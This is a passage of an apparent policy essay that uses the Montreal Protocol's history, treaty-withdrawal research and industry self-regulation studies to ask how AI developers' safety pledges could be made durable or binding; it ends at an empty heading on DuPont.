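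Amendments take longer than adjustments to enter into force. Governments agreed both kinds of change in London in June 1990. The adjustments entered into force on 7 March 1991, as the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) records. The amendment needed 20 ratifications and did not enter into force until August 1992, and then only for the countries that had ratified it. Some countries took many more years to ratify, although 197 of the 198 parties have now ratified every amendment except Kigali.

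The European Commission's power to change the AI Act's compute threshold resembles the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure, but the protocol also has expert reviews on a fixed timetable, which force governments to look at the evidence.

### Experts on a fixed timetable

Article 6 requires the parties to have experts reassess the controls at least every four years. Three panels do this work. One covers the science of the ozone layer, and another covers the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment. The third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), covers alternatives to the controlled chemicals and their costs.

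NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, has published a timetable for the 2026 scientific assessment that gives an idea of how much checking this involves. Outside experts reviewed the second drafts in April, the authors agreed on the main messages in Geneva in July, and the executive summary was due at the Ozone Secretariat in September. The full report is due by 31 December.

TEAP is the more unusual body because many of its members have worked for the companies that make or use the chemicals. They know whether a substitute works in a real factory, but they also have conflicts of interest. A company might exaggerate the difficulty of giving up a chemical it sells, or the ease of switching to one it has patented. Putting makers, users and officials on the same committees helps, since they don't all want the same answer.

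### Trade bans, extra time and money

From 1990 the parties had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the protocol, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. Bans on products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, followed. These restrictions made it hard to profit from staying out, because a country that kept making CFCs would have fewer and fewer places to sell them. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it obeyed the protocol's limits.

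Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person could delay each step by ten years. China and India still stayed out at first because they expected to need hundreds of millions of refrigerators and did not want to pay Western companies for CFC substitutes.

They joined after the London meeting created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' "incremental costs", the extra expense of complying. For instance, the fund can pay for the equipment a refrigerator factory needs to handle a different coolant, but not for a new factory the owner wanted anyway. Developed countries top up the fund every three years.

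The latest funding round disappointed the recipients. TEAP had estimated that they would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, or 41–57% of that estimate. Only $360 million was new money, and the other $335 million was left over from earlier rounds.

Donors had some reason to be cautious. They objected that TEAP had calculated costs from countries' baselines instead of their actual consumption, and that the previous round, the largest ever at just under $1 billion, had supplied far more than recipients could spend. But the next three years include the final phase-out of HCFCs in developing countries, and if TEAP's estimate is even roughly right, the fund could run short during the phase-out.

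### When a country breaks the rules

Each party reports its production, imports and exports every year. If the figures show that a country has exceeded a limit, an Implementation Committee of ten parties looks into the case. The secretariat, another party or the country itself can also raise a problem. The committee usually negotiates a plan with dates for getting back under the limit. The full meeting of the parties can offer help, issue a warning or suspend the country's trading rights under the treaty.

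The protocol's procedure for countries that miss their targets is deliberately gentle. Russia admitted in 1995 that it could not stop making CFCs on time. The parties restricted its exports, and foreign donors paid to close its CFC factories, which shut at the end of 2000. A harsher response might have led Russia to leave or to stop reporting honestly.

In November 2025 the parties went further and suspended North Korea's trade in HCFCs, the first time they had suspended a party's trade in this way, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. North Korea remains in the ozone treaty under sanctions, whereas it left the NPT.

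### From HCFCs to the Kigali Amendment

HCFCs break down lower in the atmosphere than CFCs, so less of their chlorine reaches the ozone layer. They allowed a faster phase-out of CFCs, but they still did some damage, and growing demand for cooling could have cancelled out much of the benefit. Governments therefore limited HCFCs in 1992 and later brought forward their phase-out dates. Companies turned to HFCs, which contain no chlorine.

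By 2016 the world's use of HFCs was growing by 10–15% a year, mainly because the protocol had removed the alternatives. No adjustment could deal with this, since HFCs were not on the protocol's list of controlled substances and had an ozone-depletion potential of zero. The parties negotiated for seven years before agreeing on an amendment.

Some governments had objected that HFCs belonged under the UN climate agreements. *The Kigali Amendment* (Ozone Secretariat, 2026) gives the legal answer that the protocol's parent treaty, the Vienna Convention, covers harm from changes in the climate that affect the ozone layer. The practical answer was that the protocol already had the panels, the fund and a working relationship with the few companies that make these gases.

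The amendment measures HFCs by their warming effect in place of ODP, and governments agreed to reduce them without eliminating them:

| Group | First controls | Final reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries | 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| India, Gulf states and some other hot countries | 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The Ozone Secretariat expects the schedule to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, the top of the 0.3–0.5°C range in the 2022 scientific assessment.

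By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, according to allAfrica. The other 22 include Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Qatar, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Together the 22 have less than a tenth of the world's people, but several have very hot summers and a growing demand for air conditioning. From 2033, parties to the amendment may not trade HFCs with countries outside it, which gives these governments a reason to join before then.

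### How scientists caught the secret CFC-11

CFC-11 was once the standard gas for blowing insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, and every developing country was supposed to have stopped producing it by 2010. Old foam still leaks the gas, so scientists expected emissions to decline slowly as the gas left in the foam ran out.

They can calculate emissions without asking anyone for a report. Sunlight destroys about one part in 52 of the CFC-11 in the atmosphere each year, so:

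emissions = amount destroyed + change in the total

Suppose the atmosphere holds about 5.2 million tonnes of a chemical, and sunlight destroys about 100,000 tonnes of it a year. If the total falls by 50,000 tonnes a year, people must be emitting the other 50,000. If the fall then slows to 37,000 tonnes a year, emissions must have risen to 63,000.

Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 25%, or 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000 tonnes. Changes in air circulation could explain only part of the slowdown. Leaks from old foam would have had to double suddenly, which was hard to believe, so new production was the most likely cause. The difference in CFC-11 levels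 between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, and air arriving in Hawaii carried extra CFC-11 together with other industrial gases from East Asia.

Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the source in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019). They used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, and ran weather models backwards to find where the polluted air had come from. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly in and around Shandong and Hebei. This was at least 40–60% of the global increase. Measurements did not cover the rest of the world well enough to locate the remainder. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had also contacted Chinese foam makers, and several said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternative.

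China then carried out inspections and prosecuted some offenders, although it reported finding much less illegal production than the measurements implied. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018–2019* (Montzka et al., 2021) estimated that emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, in one year. That brought emissions back to about their average for 2008 to 2012.

The protocol's reporting system missed all of this because illegal producers don't report what they make. Scientists detected it with instruments that national research agencies run for their own purposes, but about five years passed between the start of the increase and its publication. The parties never formally found China in non-compliance. Publicity and pressure seem to have achieved more than the official procedure, although China's membership gave other governments a clear right to complain and Beijing a promise to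 enforce at home.

A similar problem with another gas has lasted longer. HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, and each tonne warms the planet as much as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Reported emissions dropped sharply around 2014, but the amount in the air did not show a matching drop. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) puts the gap at 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes, equivalent to about 140 to 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Eastern and northern China could account for 20–50% of it, according to the environmental group NRDC. In November 2026 the parties asked for more scientific analysis and encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily.

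More monitoring stations would help find the source. At the same meeting, the parties discussed building some in regions that have few, but could not agree on how host countries would operate them. Existing stations are also closing, and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) has warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

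### Is the ozone layer recovering?

The ozone layer is recovering, but slowly, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. Levels of ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen about a third of the way from their peak around 2000 to their level before the ozone hole. According to the 2022 scientific assessment, cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue.

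The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to the protocol's effect. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992. At its worst it was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica, and estimates that the hole would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

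To judge the protocol's effect, scientists also have to estimate what would have happened without it. Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which the use of ozone-depleting chemicals kept growing by 3% a year, and two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. That is probably too gloomy as a forecast, since countries would surely have acted as skin cancer rates rose. The United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. But waiting would have done lasting damage, because the CFCs already in the air would have kept destroying ozone for decades.

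### What the protocol does not control

The largest legal gap concerns feedstocks, chemicals that factories use up in making something else. The protocol exempts them from its limits because governments assumed that only 0.5% would escape, according to *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026). Actual losses are larger, and industry now uses more feedstocks. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstock emissions and debris from spacecraft could together delay the ozone layer's full recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s. In 2025 the parties postponed a decision on feedstocks.

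Stored chemicals are another problem. Old refrigerators, foam and fire extinguishers still contain large amounts of CFCs and halons, which engineers call banks. The protocol limits how much countries make and buy, so letting an old refrigerator leak does not violate it. The illegal CFC-11 made this worse, adding an estimated 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes to the banks by 2020, according to Montzka and colleagues. The fund is now helping 127 developing countries inventory their stored chemicals and plan how to collect and destroy them.

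Nitrous oxide, which comes mostly from farming, also destroys ozone, but the protocol does not limit it. Lesotho asked for a new assessment of it in July 2026 but withdrew the request. The methods that worked for CFCs would be hard to apply to nitrous oxide, because a few dozen factories made CFCs, while hundreds of millions of farmers use fertiliser.

### Did trade bans or expert panels do the work?

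The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), gives most of the credit to incentives. Countries are usually tempted to let others pay for a clean environment. The trade bans reversed this because each new member made staying outside more costly. Once enough countries had joined, the rest had good reason to follow. The threat was also believable because members gained from enforcing the bans, which kept CFC production from moving to non-members.

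Barrett also points to an unusually favourable balance of costs and benefits. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the cost. The United States therefore had good reason to make the cuts even without a treaty, and needed one mainly to bring in other countries.

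Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), puts more weight on learning. In 1987 many companies believed they could not do without CFCs, and nobody knew how cheap the alternatives would be. The technology panels helped to find out. Electronics companies, for example, had used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards. When their engineers compared methods, they found that water-based cleaners worked for many boards and that some boards needed no cleaning. The engineers took these solutions back to their companies, and the panels could then tell governments that deeper cuts were practical. Governments tightened the limits, which gave companies a reason to look for more alternatives.

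Barrett better explains why nearly every country joined, though the Multilateral Fund also helped bring in China and India. Trade bans cannot explain why the limits became so much stricter, because they punish countries just as much for staying out of a weak treaty as a strong one. Low costs can explain it, but governments first had to discover that the costs were low, and in 1987 they agreed to only half the cut that later proved affordable. Parson's account explains the stricter limits better. It explains less about HFC-23, where experts have reported the same gap several times and governments have mostly responded by asking for another report.

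## Do binding treaties last longer than voluntary pledges?

Governments seldom leave treaties, whereas AI companies weakened some of their main promises within three years. But the treaties' binding status explains only part of this difference. States tend to sign treaties they already intend to obey, some non-binding arrangements have lasted for decades, and leaders have suddenly dropped binding ones. A legal duty mainly makes leaving slower and more public, and gives others the right to object. A company could build some of these constraints into its own pledge.

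### Why keep a promise that has become expensive?

A promise is credible if its maker will still have good reason to keep it once it becomes expensive. As a rough rule, the maker will keep it if:

cost of keeping it < expected penalty + lost benefits + harm to reputation + difficulty of getting out

The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose a developer would lose $100 million by delaying a model to run tests that the law requires. New York's RAISE Act caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, so even if the developer were certain to pay it, the expected penalty would be only 1% of the cost of the delay. Under the EU's AI Act, a company with yearly sales of $10 billion could be fined $300 million, so a one-in-three chance of paying would match that cost. Both duties are legally binding, but compliance with New York's depends much more on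 the other terms in the formula.

Members have the most to lose by leaving an agreement when the other members can shut them out. A country that left the Montreal Protocol would find it hard to buy or sell the controlled chemicals. A company that drops a safety pledge usually keeps its customers, and may gain some if it can release products sooner.

Concern for reputation can keep a government to a voluntary pledge, but breaking a treaty puts more of that reputation at risk. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, argue that a government which breaks a treaty damages more than its standing on one policy, because all treaties rest on the principle that states keep them. Even lawful withdrawal seems to harm a state's relations with the remaining members. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, studied 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty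 on its own. Over the next seven years, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with that state, while countries outside the treaty showed no similar reaction. Some of the effect may come from quarrels that led to the withdrawal, and a government that badly wants to leave could easily accept a drop of this size.

Domestic procedure can also make a treaty harder to leave. South Africa's government gave notice in 2016 that it would leave the International Criminal Court, but cancelled the notice after a South African court ruled that it needed parliament's approval. In the United States, by contrast, a president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to join a treaty, but presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate, and American courts have so far declined to stop them.

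### How hard is it to leave?

| Arrangement | How to leave | Minimum wait | What the leaver loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's safety framework | Publish a new version | None | Some trust among staff, customers and officials |
| New York's RAISE Act | Stop developing, deploying and operating frontier models in the state | None | The New York market |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Tell the other members | None | A say over the export lists, and information about other members' refused sales |
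| NPT | Notify all members and the UN Security Council, with reasons | Three months | Much of its civilian nuclear trade, and possibly more through sanctions |
| Montreal Protocol | Give written notice | One year | Trade in controlled chemicals, and money from the fund if it is a developing country |

The company has by far the easiest exit, even under California's SB 53, which lets it justify the change afterwards.

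A waiting period before withdrawal gives the other members time to bargain. In 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates mail between countries. He cancelled the withdrawal before the waiting period ended, after the other members agreed to terms that lowered American costs. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) describes this case and estimates that governments do not carry out about 90% of their threats to leave.

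Leaving is also legally different from cheating. Helfer (2005) points out in *Exiting Treaties* that a state which withdraws properly ends its future duties but still has to answer for earlier violations. It loses its vote and any benefits reserved for members, but it may keep its reputation for obeying the rules, since it has announced its withdrawal and opened itself to scrutiny. A government that cheats in secret hopes to keep both its reputation and the benefits.

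### How often do governments leave?

States regularly withdraw from multilateral treaties, but far less often than they ratify them. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals and 32,021 ratifications between 1945 and 2004, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. From 1975 to 2004, a state left a treaty about once every ten days. These withdrawals were concentrated in a few treaties. Of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945, only 191 (3.5%) had lost any members this way. Older treaties had lost members more often, perhaps because some had become outdated.

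Schmidt found far fewer withdrawals, 572 between 1945 and 2010, or about one for every 130 of the 74,255 ratifications in that period. Schmidt included only cases in which one state left while the others remained bound. Helfer also counted less contentious withdrawals, such as what he calls housekeeping, in which a government leaves outdated treaties, and cases in which a government gives up an old labour convention because it has ratified the revised version.

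Withdrawals from international organisations are rarer still. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found 387 between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, with no increase in recent decades. About half of the departing states later rejoined. The United States may now be breaking from this pattern. In January 2026 President Trump announced that it would leave 66 international bodies. Only six of them are formal organisations with a founding treaty and a secretariat, according to Good Authority's *Good to know exiting an international organization*, but the United States had never left more than two such organisations in a year.

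These figures measure only legal force. A government that ignores a treaty without leaving it is counted the same as one that complies. Nobody has made a comparable count of abandoned company pledges, so the low rate of withdrawal does not by itself show that treaties last longer.

### Why treaties include a way out

An exit clause can persuade more states to join a treaty and accept stricter duties, because governments cannot foresee how the treaty will turn out and risk less by signing if they can leave. Helfer also writes that if leaving is too easy, members may threaten to leave whenever the rules become inconvenient, and the others will hesitate to spend money on complying. A refrigerator company, for example, might put off building a CFC-free factory if it expected its government to leave the Montreal Protocol the following year.

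Withdrawal clauses vary a lot, which suggests that governments think about them carefully. Some treaties let members leave at any time, some only after a fixed number of years, and others only at set intervals. Most do not require a reason. Arms control treaties often do, but the departing state usually decides for itself whether its reason is good enough.

Exit clauses are especially useful to countries that expect to lose votes. In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans found that among international organisations founded between 1945 and 2014, exit clauses were more common in those that decided by majority or weighted voting than in those that required unanimity. Under unanimity, any member could block a change it disliked. The Montreal Protocol fits this pattern, since a country outvoted on an adjustment can leave. A treaty that let a majority of governments lower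 a compute threshold would probably need a similar clause.

States sometimes leave a treaty even when it has no exit clause. In the 1950s the Soviet Union and several of its allies left the World Health Organization, whose founding treaty had no such clause. They later returned, paid part of the dues they had missed, and agreed to treat their withdrawal as a temporary pause in participation.

### What happened when the chemical industry regulated itself

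Other industries made voluntary promises long before AI companies did. According to Nash, American trade associations have adopted environmental codes only in industries the public considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. The chemical industry became one of these after a 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later, its American trade association created Responsible Care, ten principles and more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

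Under Responsible Care, as under the AI safety frameworks, each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. The code required members to have a programme for reducing waste, for instance, but did not specify by how much. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the rules, but had never done so.

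In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the chemical industry's self-regulation worked. They used official records of toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity and calculated how much pollution to expect from a facility of a given size and line of business, so that they could compare each company with others that did similar work.

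Dirtier companies were more likely to be members of the programme, and members did not improve faster than non-members. In some statistical models they improved more slowly, though this difference disappeared when King and Lenox compared each company with its own earlier record. Meanwhile the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could point to a large improvement since joining even though the programme had probably not caused it.

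The results fit both adverse selection, in which bad performers join to improve their image, and moral hazard, in which companies make less effort once membership protects them from criticism. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) discusses both problems. The study is limited because members may have reported their emissions more carefully, and because toxic emissions are only one of the things Responsible Care covered.

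King and Lenox contrast the programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect one another's plants. The institute twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which ordered one plant to shut down. The institute's members knew that they could lose their licence to operate after a bad inspection.

A programme can also do some good with weaker enforcement than that. ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard, requires outside auditors to certify each site, but their reports are not public and the penalties are light. In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than the others. They tried to account for the possibility that cleaner facilities had chosen to join, but could not rule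 it out. King later reached a similar view about audits, writing in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the more successful programmes often use outsiders to check compliance, and that campaign groups or the threat of regulation keep members in line.

By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its original codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

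### Do states sign only what they already mean to do?

Suppose six of ten AI developers already let outsiders test their models. Those six sign a pledge to allow testing, and the other four refuse. If all six keep the pledge and the other four still don't allow tests, the pledge looks effective even though no company has changed its behavior.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom applied this argument to treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). States obey most treaties they sign, but this may be because the treaties require little beyond what those states would have done anyway. To judge a treaty, one has to estimate what its members would have done without it. Tougher penalties do not remove this problem. Spilker (2012) notes that when a trade agreement allows economic benefits to be withdrawn over human rights abuses, governments consider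 this before joining. The worst abusers may stay out.

Political scientists have debated this question most closely in the case of Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Governments that accept it promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, for example by preventing an importer from buying dollars to pay a foreign supplier. They cannot formally take the promise back. Because the Fund does not directly reward countries for accepting or punish them for refusing, Article VIII is close to a test of what a legal promise adds by itself.

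In data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, countries that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26% of yearly observations (350 of 1,354), compared with 76% (1,326 of 1,746) for countries that had not. Beth Simmons estimated in 2000 that the legal promise accounted for up to 27 percentage points of this 50-point gap, after allowing for economic conditions and other influences.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that most of the change came before countries signed. In roughly the four years before they accepted the article, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. The Fund also encouraged countries to sign only after they had removed their restrictions. Von Stein modeled the decisions to sign and to restrict payments jointly, allowing for unmeasured influences on both, such as a government's belief in open markets. The legal commitment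 made new restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after a country lifted its old ones, but made almost no difference by the second year. Differences in which countries chose to sign accounted for 31% to 95% of the effect found by a simpler model, depending on the year.

Simmons and Hopkins replied that the new method was unreliable. When they removed the hidden influences from von Stein's model, the estimated effect rose by only about four percentage points, so other choices, such as how to allow for the passage of time, explained most of the disagreement. They preferred matching each signatory with a similar country that had not signed. They found good matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories, with the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and similar incomes, openness to trade and other characteristics. In the year after signing, signatories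 were 24 percentage points less likely than their matches to restrict payments (95% confidence interval 4 to 43).

They also questioned what the early changes meant. A government may remove its restrictions because it wants to sign, in which case the treaty influenced it before it was legally bound. A treaty can both attract countries that intend to comply and hold them to that commitment later.

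Simmons and Hopkins better explain how selection and constraint fit together, but matching cannot adjust for unmeasured intentions. Both their analysis and von Stein's find that the legal promise had some effect at first. How long the effect lasts matters more for durability, but the two analyses leave this open, since the effect von Stein estimates fades quickly and Simmons and Hopkins followed countries only to the year after they signed.

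### Pledges that lasted and treaties that did not

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has issued export guidelines since the 1970s without a treaty. Similar groups have covered chemical and biological materials since 1985, missile technology since 1987, and conventional arms and civilian goods with military uses since 1996. Members write the guidelines into their own export laws, so a company that breaks them may be committing a crime at home, although no international court can punish a member that ignores them. Members also tell one another when they refuse a sale, which makes it harder for the buyer to get the same item from another member.

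These groups have lasted, but they have been less successful at keeping their rules up to date. They normally decide by consensus, and since 2022 Russia's membership has made it difficult to update the list of civilian goods with military uses. The United States and several allies have responded by adding their own controls on items such as quantum computers and chipmaking equipment.

Nuclear testing is an even clearer exception. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature that year but has never entered into force. Even so, none of the five announced another test explosion for nearly three decades. Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty in 2023 but said it would not test unless the United States did. Earthquake sensors can detect all but very small explosions,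 and a country that resumed testing would give its rivals a reason to do the same. The established nuclear powers can also check their warheads with computer simulations, which makes the promise not to test easier to keep. That promise is still fragile, however. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear testing to begin, and his energy secretary had to explain that this did not mean nuclear explosions.

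Some legally binding measures have ended much faster. In February 2023, Vladimir Putin announced in a speech that Russia was suspending its part in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. The treaty required three months' notice of withdrawal and had no provision for suspension. North Korea claimed it needed to give only one more day's notice to leave the NPT. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. The order was binding on companies, but a later president could revoke it.

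The formula explains these cases better than a division into binding and voluntary. The testing moratoria carried no legal penalty, but countries gave up little by keeping them, and a breach would have been obvious. New START was binding, but by 2023 Putin saw little benefit in keeping it and had little goodwill with the United States left to lose. A legal duty matters most when the reasons to stay and to leave are nearly balanced, because a few months' notice gives others time to offer a better deal, and a court or parliament may refuse to let the government withdraw.

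### Could a company's pledge be made to bind?

A company can put its promise in a contract. Under American law, a promise is generally enforceable only if the other side gives something in return, so a policy on a website is usually not enough. But a government that buys access to a model could require the developer to follow its own safety framework, and could cancel the contract or sue if the developer did not. It is difficult to find a customer who wants to enforce the promise, because one who is happy with the model may agree to drop the safety terms for a lower price.

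After the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, more than 200 clothing brands signed a binding safety agreement with trade unions, which had strong reasons to enforce it. Independent engineers inspected the factories, and the unions could take a brand to binding arbitration. They brought two cases, and in 2018 one brand settled by agreeing to pay $2.3 million. An AI developer could make a similar contract with a staff association or a safety organisation. An agreement among competing developers would be riskier because, as King and Lenox note, competition law often limits the penalties an industry can impose on its own members.

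A corporate charter is harder to change than a policy. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, both the board and the shareholders must normally approve an amendment, and the charter can require more than a simple majority. It could also give an independent body a veto over changes that weaken safety rules. But usually only shareholders can sue to enforce a charter, and they may want faster releases. Public officials can also enforce safety commitments when they have legal power over the company. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained a commitment that its directors would consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security. The non-profit that controls OpenAI also kept a safety committee with the power to stop a release.

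Consumer-protection law can make a company's public statement binding without the company's agreement. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and has often done so when companies broke their own privacy policies. Facebook settled one such case in 2012 by accepting an order on how it handled users' data, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order. A developer that advertised safety tests it had not carried out could face a similar case. The law is much less useful against a developer that announces it will stop testing next month, because such a developer has deceived nobody. The commission would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, and the people most at risk from a dangerous model may not be customers.

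The other methods depend on outside audits, which create no duty themselves, because nobody can enforce a promise without knowing that a company has broken it. The auditor needs some independence, because an auditor that the company can replace at will has reason to be lenient. A developer could agree by contract to yearly audits before Illinois makes them compulsory. The same contract could include a notice period, as the treaties do, so that a weaker framework would take effect only six months after the company announced it. A developer under pressure from a rival would find that delay burdensome, and might refuse to sign in order to keep its freedom to rewrite its framework.

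## Who defends a rule once it exists?

Legislatures can repeal laws and companies can refuse to sign contracts, so a rule's survival depends partly on who would fight to keep it. The Montreal Protocol gained strong defenders when chemical companies invested in substitutes for CFCs. Few organisations earn anything from today's AI rules, while the companies that bear the costs are rich and well organised. Even so, American chip controls have survived four years of pressure from Nvidia, and the AI industry's campaign groups did badly in the competitive races of November 2026.

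### How policies create politics

Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) reviewed research on policy feedback, in which a policy changes later politics. It distinguished two mechanisms. First, policies create resources and incentives. A farm subsidy, for instance, gives farmers a reason to lobby and some of the money to do it with. Second, policies affect how people understand their situation. Workers who see a pension contribution on every payslip tend to think they have earned the pension.

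Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* follows six American reforms after they became law. The ones that lasted broke up the old circle of officials, legislators and interest groups. Until 1978, for example, a federal board decided which routes American airlines could fly and what they could charge. Congress removed those controls and later closed the board. Airlines then spent heavily on networks built around hub airports, new airlines entered the market, and companies came to expect open competition. Restoring the controls would have meant writing off those investments, and no agency remained to run the old system.

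By contrast, the 1986 tax reform abolished many tax breaks to pay for lower rates, but the committees that granted tax breaks and the lobbyists who asked for them carried on as before. Congress soon began adding new ones.

Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, points out that Patashnik chose reforms made for the general public, without powerful interest groups behind them. Most AI safety rules fit that description, since they protect everyone a little from disasters that have not happened. Such reforms can change and still last. According to a Scholars Strategy Network brief (2015), the most durable reforms change politics in ways that protect their core principles and keep up momentum. The Montreal Protocol's repeated tightening fits this pattern.

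Patashnik and Zelizer recount that President Johnson was confident older people would defend Medicare, the public health insurance he introduced for them in the 1960s, and he was right. But in 1988 Congress added cover for very expensive illnesses and charged better-off pensioners a new tax to pay for it. Many already had similar cover, and after angry protests Congress repealed most of the law the next year. Political scientists call it negative feedback when a policy mobilises its opponents in this way. In *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, Patashnik and Zelizer call the power of reforms to change politics "contingent, conditional, and contested".

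Rules that impose costs on a few companies are especially likely to produce this reaction. In *Durable by Design?* (2020), Jordan and Moore explain that climate policies are easy to weaken because they target powerful interests and give voters no immediate, visible benefit. They write that designers of durable policies try to convince companies that deep emissions cuts are coming, so that the companies prepare for the cuts instead of trying to prevent them. Something similar happened to the world's largest producer of CFCs.

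### How DuPont changed sides

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that in the mid-1970s the American company DuPont had more than half of US capacity to make CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. When two chemists proposed in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, DuPont helped pay for research and asked officials to wait two or three years for the results. It promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant danger. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by the campaign group Greenpeace, quotes a 1975 trade magazine in which the company's chairman called the theory "a science fiction tale".

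Consumers acted before the government did. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced it would stop using CFCs in spray cans. Other large brands followed, and the government then banned most such uses. This left American producers with too many factories, and the price of CFCs, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat for more than a decade. European companies kept selling CFCs for spray cans. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, American producers lost about 20% of the world market, so DuPont learned that a national ban could hurt it and help its rivals.

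In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the restrictions to other uses, and DuPont helped organise a trade association to resist. The threat soon faded, as the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules and the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of ozone loss to 2–4%. DuPont had already identified several substitutes, but all were too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs, and it stopped paying for research on them.

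The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 revived the issue. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modelled the effects of rising production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. They concluded that the world should hold production at its existing level. Senior managers agreed, and that September the company announced its support for an international limit.

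In March 1988, six months after governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, an international scientific panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7–3%, and by up to 6% in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. Less than a week later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. By 1991 its executives were urging the EPA to speed up the phase-out.

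### Why DuPont wanted its rivals bound

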